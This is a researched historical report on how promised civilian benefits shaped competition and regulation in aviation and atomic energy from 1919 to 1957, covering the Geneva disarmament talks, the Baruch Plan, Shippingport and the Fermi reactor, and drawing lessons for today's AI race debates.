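# How promises of transformative benefit have driven racing in past dual-use technologies, and what this implies for AI

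## What a technology promise is and how it could speed up a race

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Advocates of several such technologies, including aircraft, atomic energy, weather control, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), promised enormous civilian benefits while governments or companies were competing to develop them. This raises the question of how the promises affected the competition. Thomas E. Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), linked the two in a speech in Chicago on 22 October 1953. The AEC was the civilian agency that then held a monopoly on American nuclear technology. According to Time magazine, Murray warned that "power-hungry countries" might drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race".

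Murray used "power-hungry" to mean short of electricity, and the race he had in mind was to build power stations. The Federation of American Scientists (1953) set out the reasoning in its newsletter. Weaker countries would attach themselves, first economically and then more broadly, to whichever nation first gave them usable atomic power. That nation would then probably gain control of the uranium ore that small countries mined and use it to strengthen its own nuclear arsenal. Belgium and South Africa both sold uranium and lacked other sources of energy, so supplying electricity to people there became a reason for the United States to be first.

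### The terms

Export-control officials use "dual-use" mainly for goods with civilian and military applications. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) also uses the term more broadly, for things that can serve beneficial or harmful ends, and applies it both to AI systems and to the knowledge of how to design them. Civilian and military projects can even use the same equipment. The power station that Murray announced in Chicago was to use a half-finished reactor that the AEC had been developing for an aircraft carrier.

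In this report, a promise is a public claim that a technology will bring large benefits, made before those benefits exist. This excludes private memoranda, which cannot sway voters or a legislature, and claims about things people already use. For example, Murray called the atom "a God-given instrument to do the constructive work of mankind" when the United States had no working civilian nuclear power station. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019) quotes the line from the AEC's official history. Calling a claim a promise does not imply that it was false or insincere, and some promises came true.

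*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that common stories about AI "shape the space for negotiating technology" and so eventually have material consequences. This is plausible in general, but it does not establish whether a particular promise changed a particular decision.

A race is a contest in which developers speed up because they fear a rival will finish first. Two laboratories working as fast as they can on a vaccine are not racing if each would be delighted for the other to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. Some experimental evidence suggests that the fear of losing itself contributes to this willingness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against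 an opponent. Those who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move, so risk preference alone could not explain their choices. This was a laboratory game, though, and governments and companies may not make decisions the same way.

People can also talk about a race when there isn't one. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

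Restraint is a decision to slow, limit or stop a technology that its developers could have pursued. Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology or at least from deploying it. The narrow sense would exclude a moratorium, which is a temporary, agreed halt to a defined kind of work. It would also exclude pacing, the word people used in 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. Even the wider sense excludes a programme that ends because the machine does not work or the money runs out.

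### From promise to haste

The cost-of-delay argument is that each year without the technology means lives or wealth lost, no matter who builds it. Suppose a train kills someone most winters at a village's level crossing. Each year the council delays building a footbridge probably means another death, and the villagers do not care which firm builds it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a full version of this argument for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He points to the 170,000 people who die every day, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise prove fatal. His simplest calculation gives people now alive 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it they get about 1,400, on the assumption that new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.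 Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the size of the promised benefit. When Bostrom considers a gain of only 20 years, the inequality becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the tolerable risk drops from 97% to one in three. A larger benefit justifies a larger risk, so an advocate who overstates the benefit also overstates the acceptable risk. The calculation also compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets developers wait while safety research lowers the risk, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years.

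Some people who accept that delay is harmful still do not favour speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year of delay forfeits an immense number of future lives worth living, but that utilitarians should still maximise safety rather than speed, because the probability that this large future happens at all matters most. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist, and they cannot wait very long. When he posted it online, Bostrom cautioned that it leaves out other important factors that affect the best timing all things considered. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, called the position abhorrent in present circumstances. They disagree about whose lives count and how much safety a year of waiting adds, neither of which depends on who develops superintelligence first.

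The rival-gain argument is the claim that whoever builds the technology first will win power, markets or allies. For example, if two bakers want the same empty shop beside a railway station, commuters will get bread whoever takes it, but only the winner will get their business. Murray made this type of argument when he warned about the Soviet Union in support of a government building programme. Others have used it against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on AI in 2025, said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this as one of many remarks in which American policymakers invoke China to argue for light rules at home.

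A promise can also change the rules. A civilian exemption is a gap that lawmakers or negotiators leave in a ban, safety rule or liability law so that a promised civilian use can go ahead. For example, a city might close its old centre to traffic but exempt delivery vans. Residents still get their groceries, but the air stays dirtier than the ban's supporters had hoped, and a few drivers switch to vans to get around the ban.

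A gap in the rules can be more serious with a dual-use technology, because the permitted activity may produce what the rules were meant to prevent. Soviet officials made this objection to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposals, which offered international help with civilian nuclear technology. They said that more reactors generating electricity would mean more material for weapons. According to Touran, the Americans replied that safeguards could keep peaceful work from spreading the bomb. An exemption for civilian use is not always a mistake, because negotiators may be able to get a ban only by conceding it. In that case, the ban with its exemption should be compared with having no ban.

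### Why being first is a separate matter

A benefit that everyone will share is a reason to hurry, but not a reason to be first. Someone who only wants to avoid delay ought to welcome a rival's progress, publish results, and perhaps merge the two programmes. Walsh (2020), in *A Pebble in the AI Race*, makes a similar distinction between discovering something and applying it. Only the first scientist gets credit for a discovery, but the whole world can gain from applying it. Edison's and Westinghouse's companies took many of the early profits from electricity, and today people everywhere use it.

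Researchers who model AI races build the same distinction into their assumptions. One well-known model, by Armstrong and colleagues, includes a quantity called enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory. At zero enmity, a firm values a rival's safe success as highly as its own, so it has nothing to gain by cutting safety to win. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list a shared upside among the conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds in an illustrative model of three AI laboratories that competition for a commercial prize causes most of the hurry, and the wish to have the payoff sooner causes little of it.

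The same promise can support both arguments. Belgian households would have had the same light from a Soviet reactor as from an American one, but Belgium could not give its allegiance and its uranium to both countries. A shared benefit becomes a prize when the supplier expects something exclusive in return, such as a patent, a long contract or an ally.

A developer can also argue from the harm of delay to the need to win by adding the premise that the rival would build the technology carelessly or keep the benefits for itself. That premise is sometimes true, but it has to be supported by evidence about the rival, not by evidence about how many lives the technology would save.

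### What to ask of each case

A promise can accompany a race without having driven it. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. Who made the promise, and what did they stand to gain?
2. Was there a real rival?
3. Which decision on pace, risk or rules changed?
4. What other cause could explain the change?
5. Did the benefit arrive?

When a person making a claim has something to gain from it, they may still be right, but it is worth looking for the same claim from someone with nothing at stake. Murray is an awkward example. He had something to gain from arguing that private companies would not do the job, because he spoke for the agency that would run the new project, but Time also described him as an ardent free-enterprise man.

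It can be hard to tell whether a rival is actually racing. A critic quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the American race with China for global dominance largely a fiction. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", the critic writes, and the actual contest, for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable humans at most mental tasks), is mainly between American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Yet belief in an exaggerated threat can still influence decisions. *The three main doctrines* also cites journalists who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials and came away with the impression that "every move, every risk was calculated" to stop China getting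 there first. So one has to ask both whether the rival was trying to win and whether the people in charge believed it was.

Many promises meet with indifference. Murray complained that when somebody mentioned the danger of falling behind, too many people were apt to reply, "So what?" Even enthusiasm is not enough to speed up a race unless it influences a decision that someone could have made differently. The AEC made such a decision in 1953, when it went ahead with a large power reactor although, as Murray acknowledged, a number of competent scientists and engineers wanted to wait until they were surer that its electricity could compete on cost.

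Even then, the promise may not be the cause. The Federation of American Scientists listed half a dozen influences on the AEC's decision, including the Soviet hydrogen bomb, pressure from industry, progress in Britain and a levelling-off in military demand. The National Security Council had already adopted competitive nuclear power as a national goal on 31 March 1953 (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986), almost seven months before Murray's Chicago speech, so the speech did not start the policy. It is better evidence of what officials thought would persuade the public than of why they adopted the policy.

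Whether a promised benefit has arrived depends partly on when one looks. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 directed atomic energy, so far as practicable, towards "improving the public welfare, increasing the standard of living" and world peace. Seven years later, before the first American commercial nuclear power stations opened, Time magazine judged that the chief product had been a growing stockpile of bombs. Even when a benefit arrives, it doesn't prove that the race was necessary, because slower or shared work might also have delivered it.

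These questions can establish whether a promise changed a particular decision, but not how often promises cause races. Historians pick cases like atomic power or weather control because they are interesting, and promises that led to dramatic contests are more interesting than those that led to nothing. The selection is also tiny compared with the number of possible cases. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment alone, and says that many of them still need much further analysis. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to list promises without knowing what followed, and include all the ones that met with indifference.

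## Civil aviation, atomic energy and the first plans for international control, 1919–1946

In August 1919, nine months after the First World War ended, British companies began daily flights between London and Paris, partly in converted bombers. Enthusiasts expected aeroplanes to speed up trade and mail, tie the British Empire together and make war less likely by bringing people from different countries into contact. According to Waqar Zaidi's history *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), British and American internationalists, who wanted strong world institutions, saw the aeroplane as a "globalizing machine of prosperity". Some of this came true fairly quickly. By 1929 Imperial Airways was carrying mail from London to Karachi in about a week.

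Aircraft also frightened people. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister and former prime minister, warned the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he reasoned that the sky was too vast for fighters to intercept most raids, so the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster. He spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing every air force and putting civil aviation under international control, and he did not ask for more bombers.

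Many internationalists wanted to use aircraft as well as restrain them. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) describes serious proposals for a world organisation with its own air force. Under the most radical proposals, the League of Nations would also have taken over the airlines. British aircraft seemed to have policed large parts of the empire cheaply, which suggested that they could also enforce international law. Zaidi argues that the British schemes of the 1930s came from national enthusiasm for aviation as well as from fear of bombing and of Germany. The airline proposals support this argument, since people who saw aviation only as a threat would have had little reason to want the League to run airlines.

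### Airliners at the disarmament conference

Governments had to deal with these ideas at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Several delegations wanted to abolish bombers, but an airliner that could carry passengers and mail for several hundred miles could carry bombs just as far. Suppose one country has 100 bombers and 20 airliners, and its neighbour has no bombers and 100 airliners. If both scrap their bombers, the neighbour ends up with five times as many aircraft that could attack a city. Converted airliners were slow and badly defended, but these weaknesses would matter less if no country had purpose-built bombers.

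The French saw Germany in roughly this way. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, but its national airline, Luft Hansa, was among the largest in Europe. André Tardieu, who led the French delegation, proposed putting civil air transport under international control and reserving the heaviest bombers for the League, which could send them against an aggressor.

German delegates answered that the other powers should abolish military aviation, as they had made Germany do, and refused to give up a national airline. The United States, which did not belong to the League, would not place its airlines under an international body either. In July 1932 the conference resolved in principle to abolish bombing from the air, but only if governments could agree on how to make the ban effective, including rules for civil aircraft, and they never did. A British draft treaty of March 1933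 made the abolition of military aircraft depend on "effective supervision" of civil aviation, and left a future commission to work out what that meant. It also let governments keep bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions, which in practice meant the colonies. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out the following year.

It is hard to say how much the objectors were protecting an industry and how much their security, because the same fleet served both. By keeping Luft Hansa, Germany kept its commercial routes as well as pilots and factories it could use to build an air force. Bomber versions of the Junkers Ju 52, one of the airline's main aircraft, took part in the attack on Guernica in 1937. The American refusal seems more commercial, since no European airliner of 1932 could have bombed New York, although dislike of the League might have been reason enough.

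Commercial motives are easier to see in the plans for the post-war world. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* recounts that British internationalists wanted a powerful international body to run aviation, partly because it would protect British airlines and hold back American ones. The Labour Party called its pamphlet on the subject *Wings for Peace*. Most American internationalists sided with their own industry and asked for "freedom of the air", with as little regulation as possible. Each group's plan for world peace favoured its own country's airlines. At a conference in Chicago in 1944, governments kept control of their own airspace and airlines, and gave a new international organisation mainly technical and safety work.

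### An authority to own the uranium

After Hiroshima, the idea of international ownership returned in a stronger form. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI, and suggest that the aviation schemes are the closest parallel to it. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the American AEC, to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned power company the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting.

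*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, was fairly restrained about the benefits. It relied on a panel of scientists who expected demonstration power plants within a few years but saw atomic power as a supplement to coal and oil. The panel saw no basis for atomic cars or aircraft. It thought atomic energy would probably be worth more for research than for power, and that the greatest benefit might be a treatment for cancer.

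Even this modest promise was an argument against a complete ban. The consultants wrote that if atomic energy had been useful only for mass destruction, the incentive to suppress it might have been very great. Some responsible people wanted to suppress the whole field anyway.

The consultants unanimously gave up the obvious alternative they had started with, which was to outlaw the bomb, let each country build its own reactors, and send inspectors to check. Much of the work is the same whether a country wants electricity or weapons. A uranium reactor that supplies heat also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so an inspector would have to work out what the operators intended to do with it. A single diffusion plant, which concentrates the type of uranium that bombs need, would take about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to keep track of individual scientists and probably students,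 which Americans would resent as much as anyone. Able people would not want the dreary job, and the inspectors would soon know less about the technology than the people trying to fool them.

National rivalry would make all this worse. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme. Countries were already competing hard for uranium, and the promise of atomic power for factories gave them another reason to compete, because it made the ore worth having even without plans for a bomb.

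Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining, run the plants that made bomb material, and carry out any research on explosives. Countries and companies could do the less dangerous work under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because inspectors would not have to determine what a uranium mine was for. Any mine that the Authority did not run would be a "red light", even if its owner said the uranium was for generating electricity.

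A ban on all uranium mining would have given the same clear signal more simply. The consultants rejected it partly because of the lost benefits, but also because they thought that no police force could suppress curiosity and that it would be dangerous to remain ignorant of what atomic weapons could do. They also thought civilian work would help the Authority recruit. Talented young people had joined the airlines because the industry was growing, and the consultants expected them to join the Authority for the same reason, whereas a job that consisted only of enforcing bans might attract the kind of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads.

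The plan still left a large civilian exemption. National and private power stations could run on "denatured" fuel, which is plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected that the Authority's own plants, which made the fuel, would have to generate about as much power as these stations, so about half of atomic power would be open to competition. A government that seized the fuel from one of these stations might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

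The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the denaturing. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, soon criticised them for relying on it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea misguided and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Denaturing was attractive because it seemed to allow private and national power stations without letting the bomb spread.

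### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power should be able to veto. He warned that the public had overestimated denaturing. He also wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships". Zaidi and Dafoe write that he shifted responsibility for mining and refining towards private industry, and suggest that he may have wanted to preserve companies' autonomy. He also wanted to limit the risk if the Soviet Union cheated, and to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan.

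The order of events was a bigger problem for the Soviet Union. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States would stop making bombs only when the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet government had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

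The Americans were also taking a risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the kind of agreement that the American consultants had rejected. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep civilian work under national control, and the Security Council veto would remain. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said at a private meeting in July that the Council could still impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

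The Soviet position later softened, at least formally. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin's papers show that in November he approved an offer of permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. At the end of December the UN commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

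Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the Soviet plants' locations to American bombers. Many American officials saw little need to compromise because they expected their monopoly to last. Groves usually predicted it would last twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko was a participant speaking with hindsight, but his claim fits Stalin's actions at the time.

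### An existing industry and an expected one

In both cases, policymakers wanted to keep the civilian use, so proposals to ban a weapon became plans to control an industry. No major delegation at Geneva proposed giving up air travel, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that policymakers ruled out a ban on nuclear technology because it would have meant giving up the benefits. If airliners or reactors were to remain, somebody had to own them or monitor them closely, which meant asking governments for far more access to their territory and economies than scrapping bombs alone would have required.

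Airlines in 1932 already had staff, routes and government funding, whereas atomic power in 1946 had no customers. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that atomic energy suited international control partly because no national pattern of control existed yet. This difference may help explain why the United States offered to internationalise uranium after refusing to internationalise airlines, although the destruction of Hiroshima is at least as good an explanation. AI is closer to the airlines in this respect because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, private companies already sell it around the world.

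Gromyko's proposal for atomic energy asked for no international ownership and would have let every country build its own reactors. It still failed, because it required the United States to disarm early and trust the Soviet Union not to build a bomb. This is evidence against the idea that civilian promises doomed the atomic energy talks by making the plans so intrusive. There is also little sign that hopes of cheap electricity set the pace of either country's work in these years, when both governments were mainly building weapons.

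The argument is stronger for aviation, because the delegates at Geneva agreed in principle to abolish bombing but then could not decide what to do about civil aircraft. Even so, any air agreement probably would not have survived Hitler's rearmament.

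## The race to build atomic power stations, 1953–1957

Americans heard extravagant promises about atomic energy almost as soon as the war ended. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) recounts early forecasts of atomic cars, power plants small enough for a single house, and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep people cool in summer. These promises were not enough to start a race. Very little came of them for about seven years, because the AEC had a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, uranium was scarce, and nearly all of the agency's resources went into weapons. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States put even more of its effort into weapons and military reactors.

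By 1953 atomic power stations looked more feasible. A small experimental reactor in Idaho had produced electricity in December 1951, the Navy was testing a reactor for a submarine, and several electricity and chemical companies had asked to take part. Britain and the Soviet Union were working on atomic power too. In March 1953 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, adopted its goal of competitive nuclear power. It expected the government to keep paying for long-term research but, according to Holl and colleagues, wanted the owners of power stations to bear the financial risks, as owners did in other industries.

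The United States did not need the electricity soon. In 1952, a presidential commission had warned that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious as early as 1975, which was still more than twenty years away. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the country had time for "a measured pace of development", and that the urgency came mostly from concern about American prestige and leadership abroad. Gordon Dean, the outgoing AEC chairman, told Congress that losing the lead would be a major setback to the country's position in the world. Representative Chet Holifield of California feared the "enormous psychological advantage" the Soviet Union would gain by putting the atom to civilian use first.

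Dean and Holifield made the rival-gain argument. The cost-of-delay argument was weak in the United States, which had plenty of coal, but stronger in countries short of fuel. Murray combined the two arguments that October when he warned about power-hungry countries.

### Shippingport

The quickest way to get a large reactor was to adapt one that engineers were already designing. Rear Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had a team at Westinghouse working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. In the spring of 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled the project as too expensive. The AEC proposed stripping out the naval features and using the rest in a power station, and Eisenhower agreed.

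A reactor of this type heats water under such high pressure that it does not boil. The hot water heats a separate supply of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. Rickover's engineers understood the design well, but nobody expected it to produce electricity at a competitive price. Holl and colleagues report some unease about building a full-size plant that had no chance of competing on price. Most of the doubts faded when Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh electricity company, offered a site at Shippingport on the Ohio River. It also offered to provide the turbine, run the station and pay part of the reactor's cost. The station reached full power in December 1957, and its electricity cost roughly ten times as much as electricity from coal.

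Competition with other countries is a fairly good explanation of why the government built a full-size station so early. An uneconomic station can still be a useful experiment, but a country that only wanted cheap electricity by the 1970s could have carried on for a while with the other four projects in the AEC's five-year plan, which were small experiments. Private companies were not pushing for Shippingport. Murray complained that many of them wanted to build reactors but all wanted the government to pay in one way or another.

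It does not explain the choice of design, which owed more to what Rickover already had. Mazuzan and Walker write that Shippingport greatly improved the commercial prospects of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, over competing types. American engineers had not yet built a full-size power station of any other type.

### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses such as electricity, medicine and farming. *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* (Davis, 2013) quotes his wish to give the weapon to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace". His advisers had spent months on drafts about nuclear war that he found too gloomy, and a Soviet thermonuclear test in August had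 made him more determined to speak openly.

The plan was also a modest disarmament proposal. Eisenhower acknowledged in private that it would favour the United States because it had the larger stockpile. For example, if one country had enough material for 1,000 bombs and another had enough for 200, and each gave away enough for 100, the first would lose a tenth of its stock and the second would lose half. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech partly propaganda but also think Eisenhower sincerely wanted to turn atomic energy to good use.

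The State Department and AEC (1957) assessed the programme in a secret report to the National Security Council. The programme's aims included holding the non-communist countries together, forestalling Soviet offers of atomic help, and keeping American access to foreign uranium. By then American diplomats had negotiated 43 agreements with other governments, and an international conference had approved the statute of the new International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Soviet Union had not accepted the disarmament part of the plan. The officials thought that three years of visible peaceful work had made other countries more tolerant of the American position on nuclear weapons and testing, though they admitted they could not measure this.

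They also worried about overselling atomic energy. Many developing countries had at first seen it as an immediate way to a richer and healthier life, and American representatives had to explain how long it would take and how much basic training it required.

The promise clearly changed foreign policy, since the 43 agreements would have had no content without it. An effect on the pace of work in the United States is harder to find. The AEC had announced the Shippingport reactor before Eisenhower spoke, and his budgets left little money for more stations like it.

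### One agency to promote and to regulate

In February 1954 Eisenhower asked Congress to let private companies own reactors. His attorney general, Brownell (1957), later said in *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise* that the country had faced "a world-wide race to develop commercial atomic power" and had to open the field to industry to develop it rapidly. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee would soon cite the same race to argue instead that the government should build the power stations itself.

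The new Atomic Energy Act, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August 1954, allowed companies to build and own reactors with a licence from the AEC. It required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. Some members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC, had considered dividing these jobs between two agencies. Mazuzan and Walker give two main reasons why Congress did not. Few people understood reactors, so two agencies would have competed for the same experts. Legislators also feared that a separate regulator would work at cross-purposes with the developers and hold back a technology that was still at an early stage.

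The first reason was practical and probably sound. The second makes sense only if the industry was expected to deliver a great deal, so here the promise did influence the rules. Congress spent little time on the dangers. Its reports on the bill said that experience since 1946 had shown that wider participation need not endanger the public, although no private company had yet run a power reactor.

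The AEC already had a committee of outside safety advisers, which the physicist Edward Teller had chaired in its early years. In most industries engineers learned from accidents, but Teller thought a single reactor accident might endanger a whole city. His committee therefore asked designers to imagine the worst accident they could and show how they would prevent it. If a committee member could think of a worse one that was still plausible, the designers had to do more work. Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The committee could only advise, and the AEC's five commissioners made the decisions.

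Early in 1955 the chemist Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who would soon be voting on licences, told his colleagues that the great danger was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He had no doubt that it was practical, and wondered only whether they could "get it there in our lifetime". His argument was about the harm of delay and did not mention the Soviet Union.

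### Strauss, Gore and the kilowatt race

Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street financier who became chairman of the AEC in July 1953, made the best-known promise in the history of nuclear power. On 16 September 1954 he told a gathering of science writers in New York that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". People still dispute whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret. The speech came too late to affect the main decisions, because Eisenhower had signed the Atomic Energy Act 17 days earlier and work at Shippingport had begun ten days earlier.

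Strauss did not want to race either. *Development of Atom Power* (1956), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes a speech he gave in Pittsburgh that June. "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race," he said, meaning a contest to have the most atomic generating capacity. The United States had plenty of ordinary power, so he thought it foolish to spend heavily on copies of primitive and uneconomic reactors. He preferred to build experimental prototypes of every promising type to find out which was safest and cheapest.

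This is consistent with his promise, because someone who expects very cheap electricity in a generation has good reason not to commit the country to an expensive design now.

Gore disagreed. Time's *Atomic Power* quotes his warning that "we are losing the race" for civilian reactors, although by then 58 companies had pledged an estimated $358 million towards building them. In 1956 he and Holifield sponsored a bill directing the AEC to build six large atomic power plants in different parts of the country. Gore said that losing to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic", and Holifield called for a "crash effort".

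Whether the United States was behind depended on the measure used. Britain opened Calder Hall, which was larger than any American atomic power station, in October 1956. The Soviet Union had been running a very small station since 1954, and it announced plans for about 2,000 megawatts by 1960, most of which it later dropped. In their secret report, the State Department and AEC argued that comparing only kilowatts left out the greater need for new power in countries short of fuel, the breadth of American research, and the fact that British and Soviet reactors were also meant to make plutonium for bombs. The officials had a motive to judge their own programme generously, but these points were fair.

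The main rival explanation for the bill is the quarrel over public and private power. Democrats had long supported government-owned electricity, particularly the Tennessee Valley Authority, and many feared that the 1954 Act would give private companies a technology that taxpayers had paid for. Strauss suspected that Gore and Holifield wanted an atomic version of the Authority. The Senate passed the bill on 12 July 1956, but the House killed it twelve days later by voting 203 to 191 to send it back to committee. Most Republicans opposed the bill, and some Democrats from coal states joined them.

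Later events suggest that party politics mattered a great deal. Democratic leaders had hinted that if the House rejected the Gore–Holifield bill, they might delay another bill that would protect reactor companies from the cost of an accident. They did delay that second bill, although both parties on the Joint Committee thought the industry needed it. This is hard to explain if they mainly feared losing to the Soviet Union. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Democratic strategists had also calculated that they would gain an election issue whether the Gore–Holifield bill passed or failed.

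The best evidence on the other side is Murray, an influential commissioner who seems to have wanted government power stations because he feared losing the race. He was the only commissioner to support the bill, even though he was a wealthy industrialist. In a dissent attached to the secret report of 1957, where he had no voters to impress, he also said that the government must build several large reactors immediately to keep its lead.

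The campaign had some effect even though the bill failed. The Press' *Commercial Atomic Power In U.S* (1956) reports that in December Strauss recommended at least five more reactors by mid-1962, with private industry given the first chance to build them. The following month the AEC said it would ask Congress for money to start the projects itself if companies did not come forward. Strauss had moved some way towards his opponents, although he still insisted on new designs.

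### The Fermi reactor

The week after the House vote, the AEC had to decide whether to allow the most ambitious of the private projects. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led a group of companies that wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit. A fast breeder turns the common form of uranium into plutonium and can make at least as much fuel as it uses. That ability was very attractive while people expected uranium to be scarce.

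It was also a much less familiar technology than the one at Shippingport. The coolant is liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Engineers had run only small fast breeders, and in November 1955 the AEC's own, in Idaho, had partly melted during an experiment, in an incident that took about two seconds. The scientists knew that this might happen and had planned to shut the reactor down quickly, but the operator misunderstood a signal and began with the slower of two shutdown methods.

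On 6 June 1956 the safety advisers wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the Fermi reactor would not endanger the public, though they had no evidence that it was unsafe either. They wanted more experiments, especially to find out why the Idaho reactor had sometimes become more reactive as it heated up (a safe reactor should become less reactive) and whether melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the Fermi reactor and start a new chain reaction.

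Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the advisers' work on fast reactors, was fairly optimistic about these questions. He put his confidence at about 95%, but said that some of his colleagues' was as low as 50%. He worried more that the companies were going straight to a large plant without a prototype. He wrote that a new technology always brought surprises, many of which could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

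The AEC's staff agreed that the safety case was incomplete, but expected the companies to complete it during construction. They recommended a conditional permit, which would let the companies build the reactor but not run it until they had satisfied the AEC that it was safe. On 1 August three commissioners voted in favour and Murray voted against. One of the three, Harold Vance, said that the AEC "would not ordinarily issue a construction permit" before it was satisfied about safety. He made an exception because waiting "might delay a very important program", and because he thought the chances of solving the problems were good.

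Such direct evidence that a promise changed a decision is rare. Vance described the usual practice, said he was departing from it, and gave the cost of delay as his reason. Fear of rivals may have contributed indirectly. In June Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had told Strauss that the country was falling behind and that Cisler's group did not intend to build its reactor soon. Strauss replied that the group would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit.

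The chairman of the safety advisers called the decision "temporarily a happy solution", because the AEC would speed up its own research and could still refuse to let the reactor run. Critics replied that refusing would be much harder once the companies had spent tens of millions of dollars.

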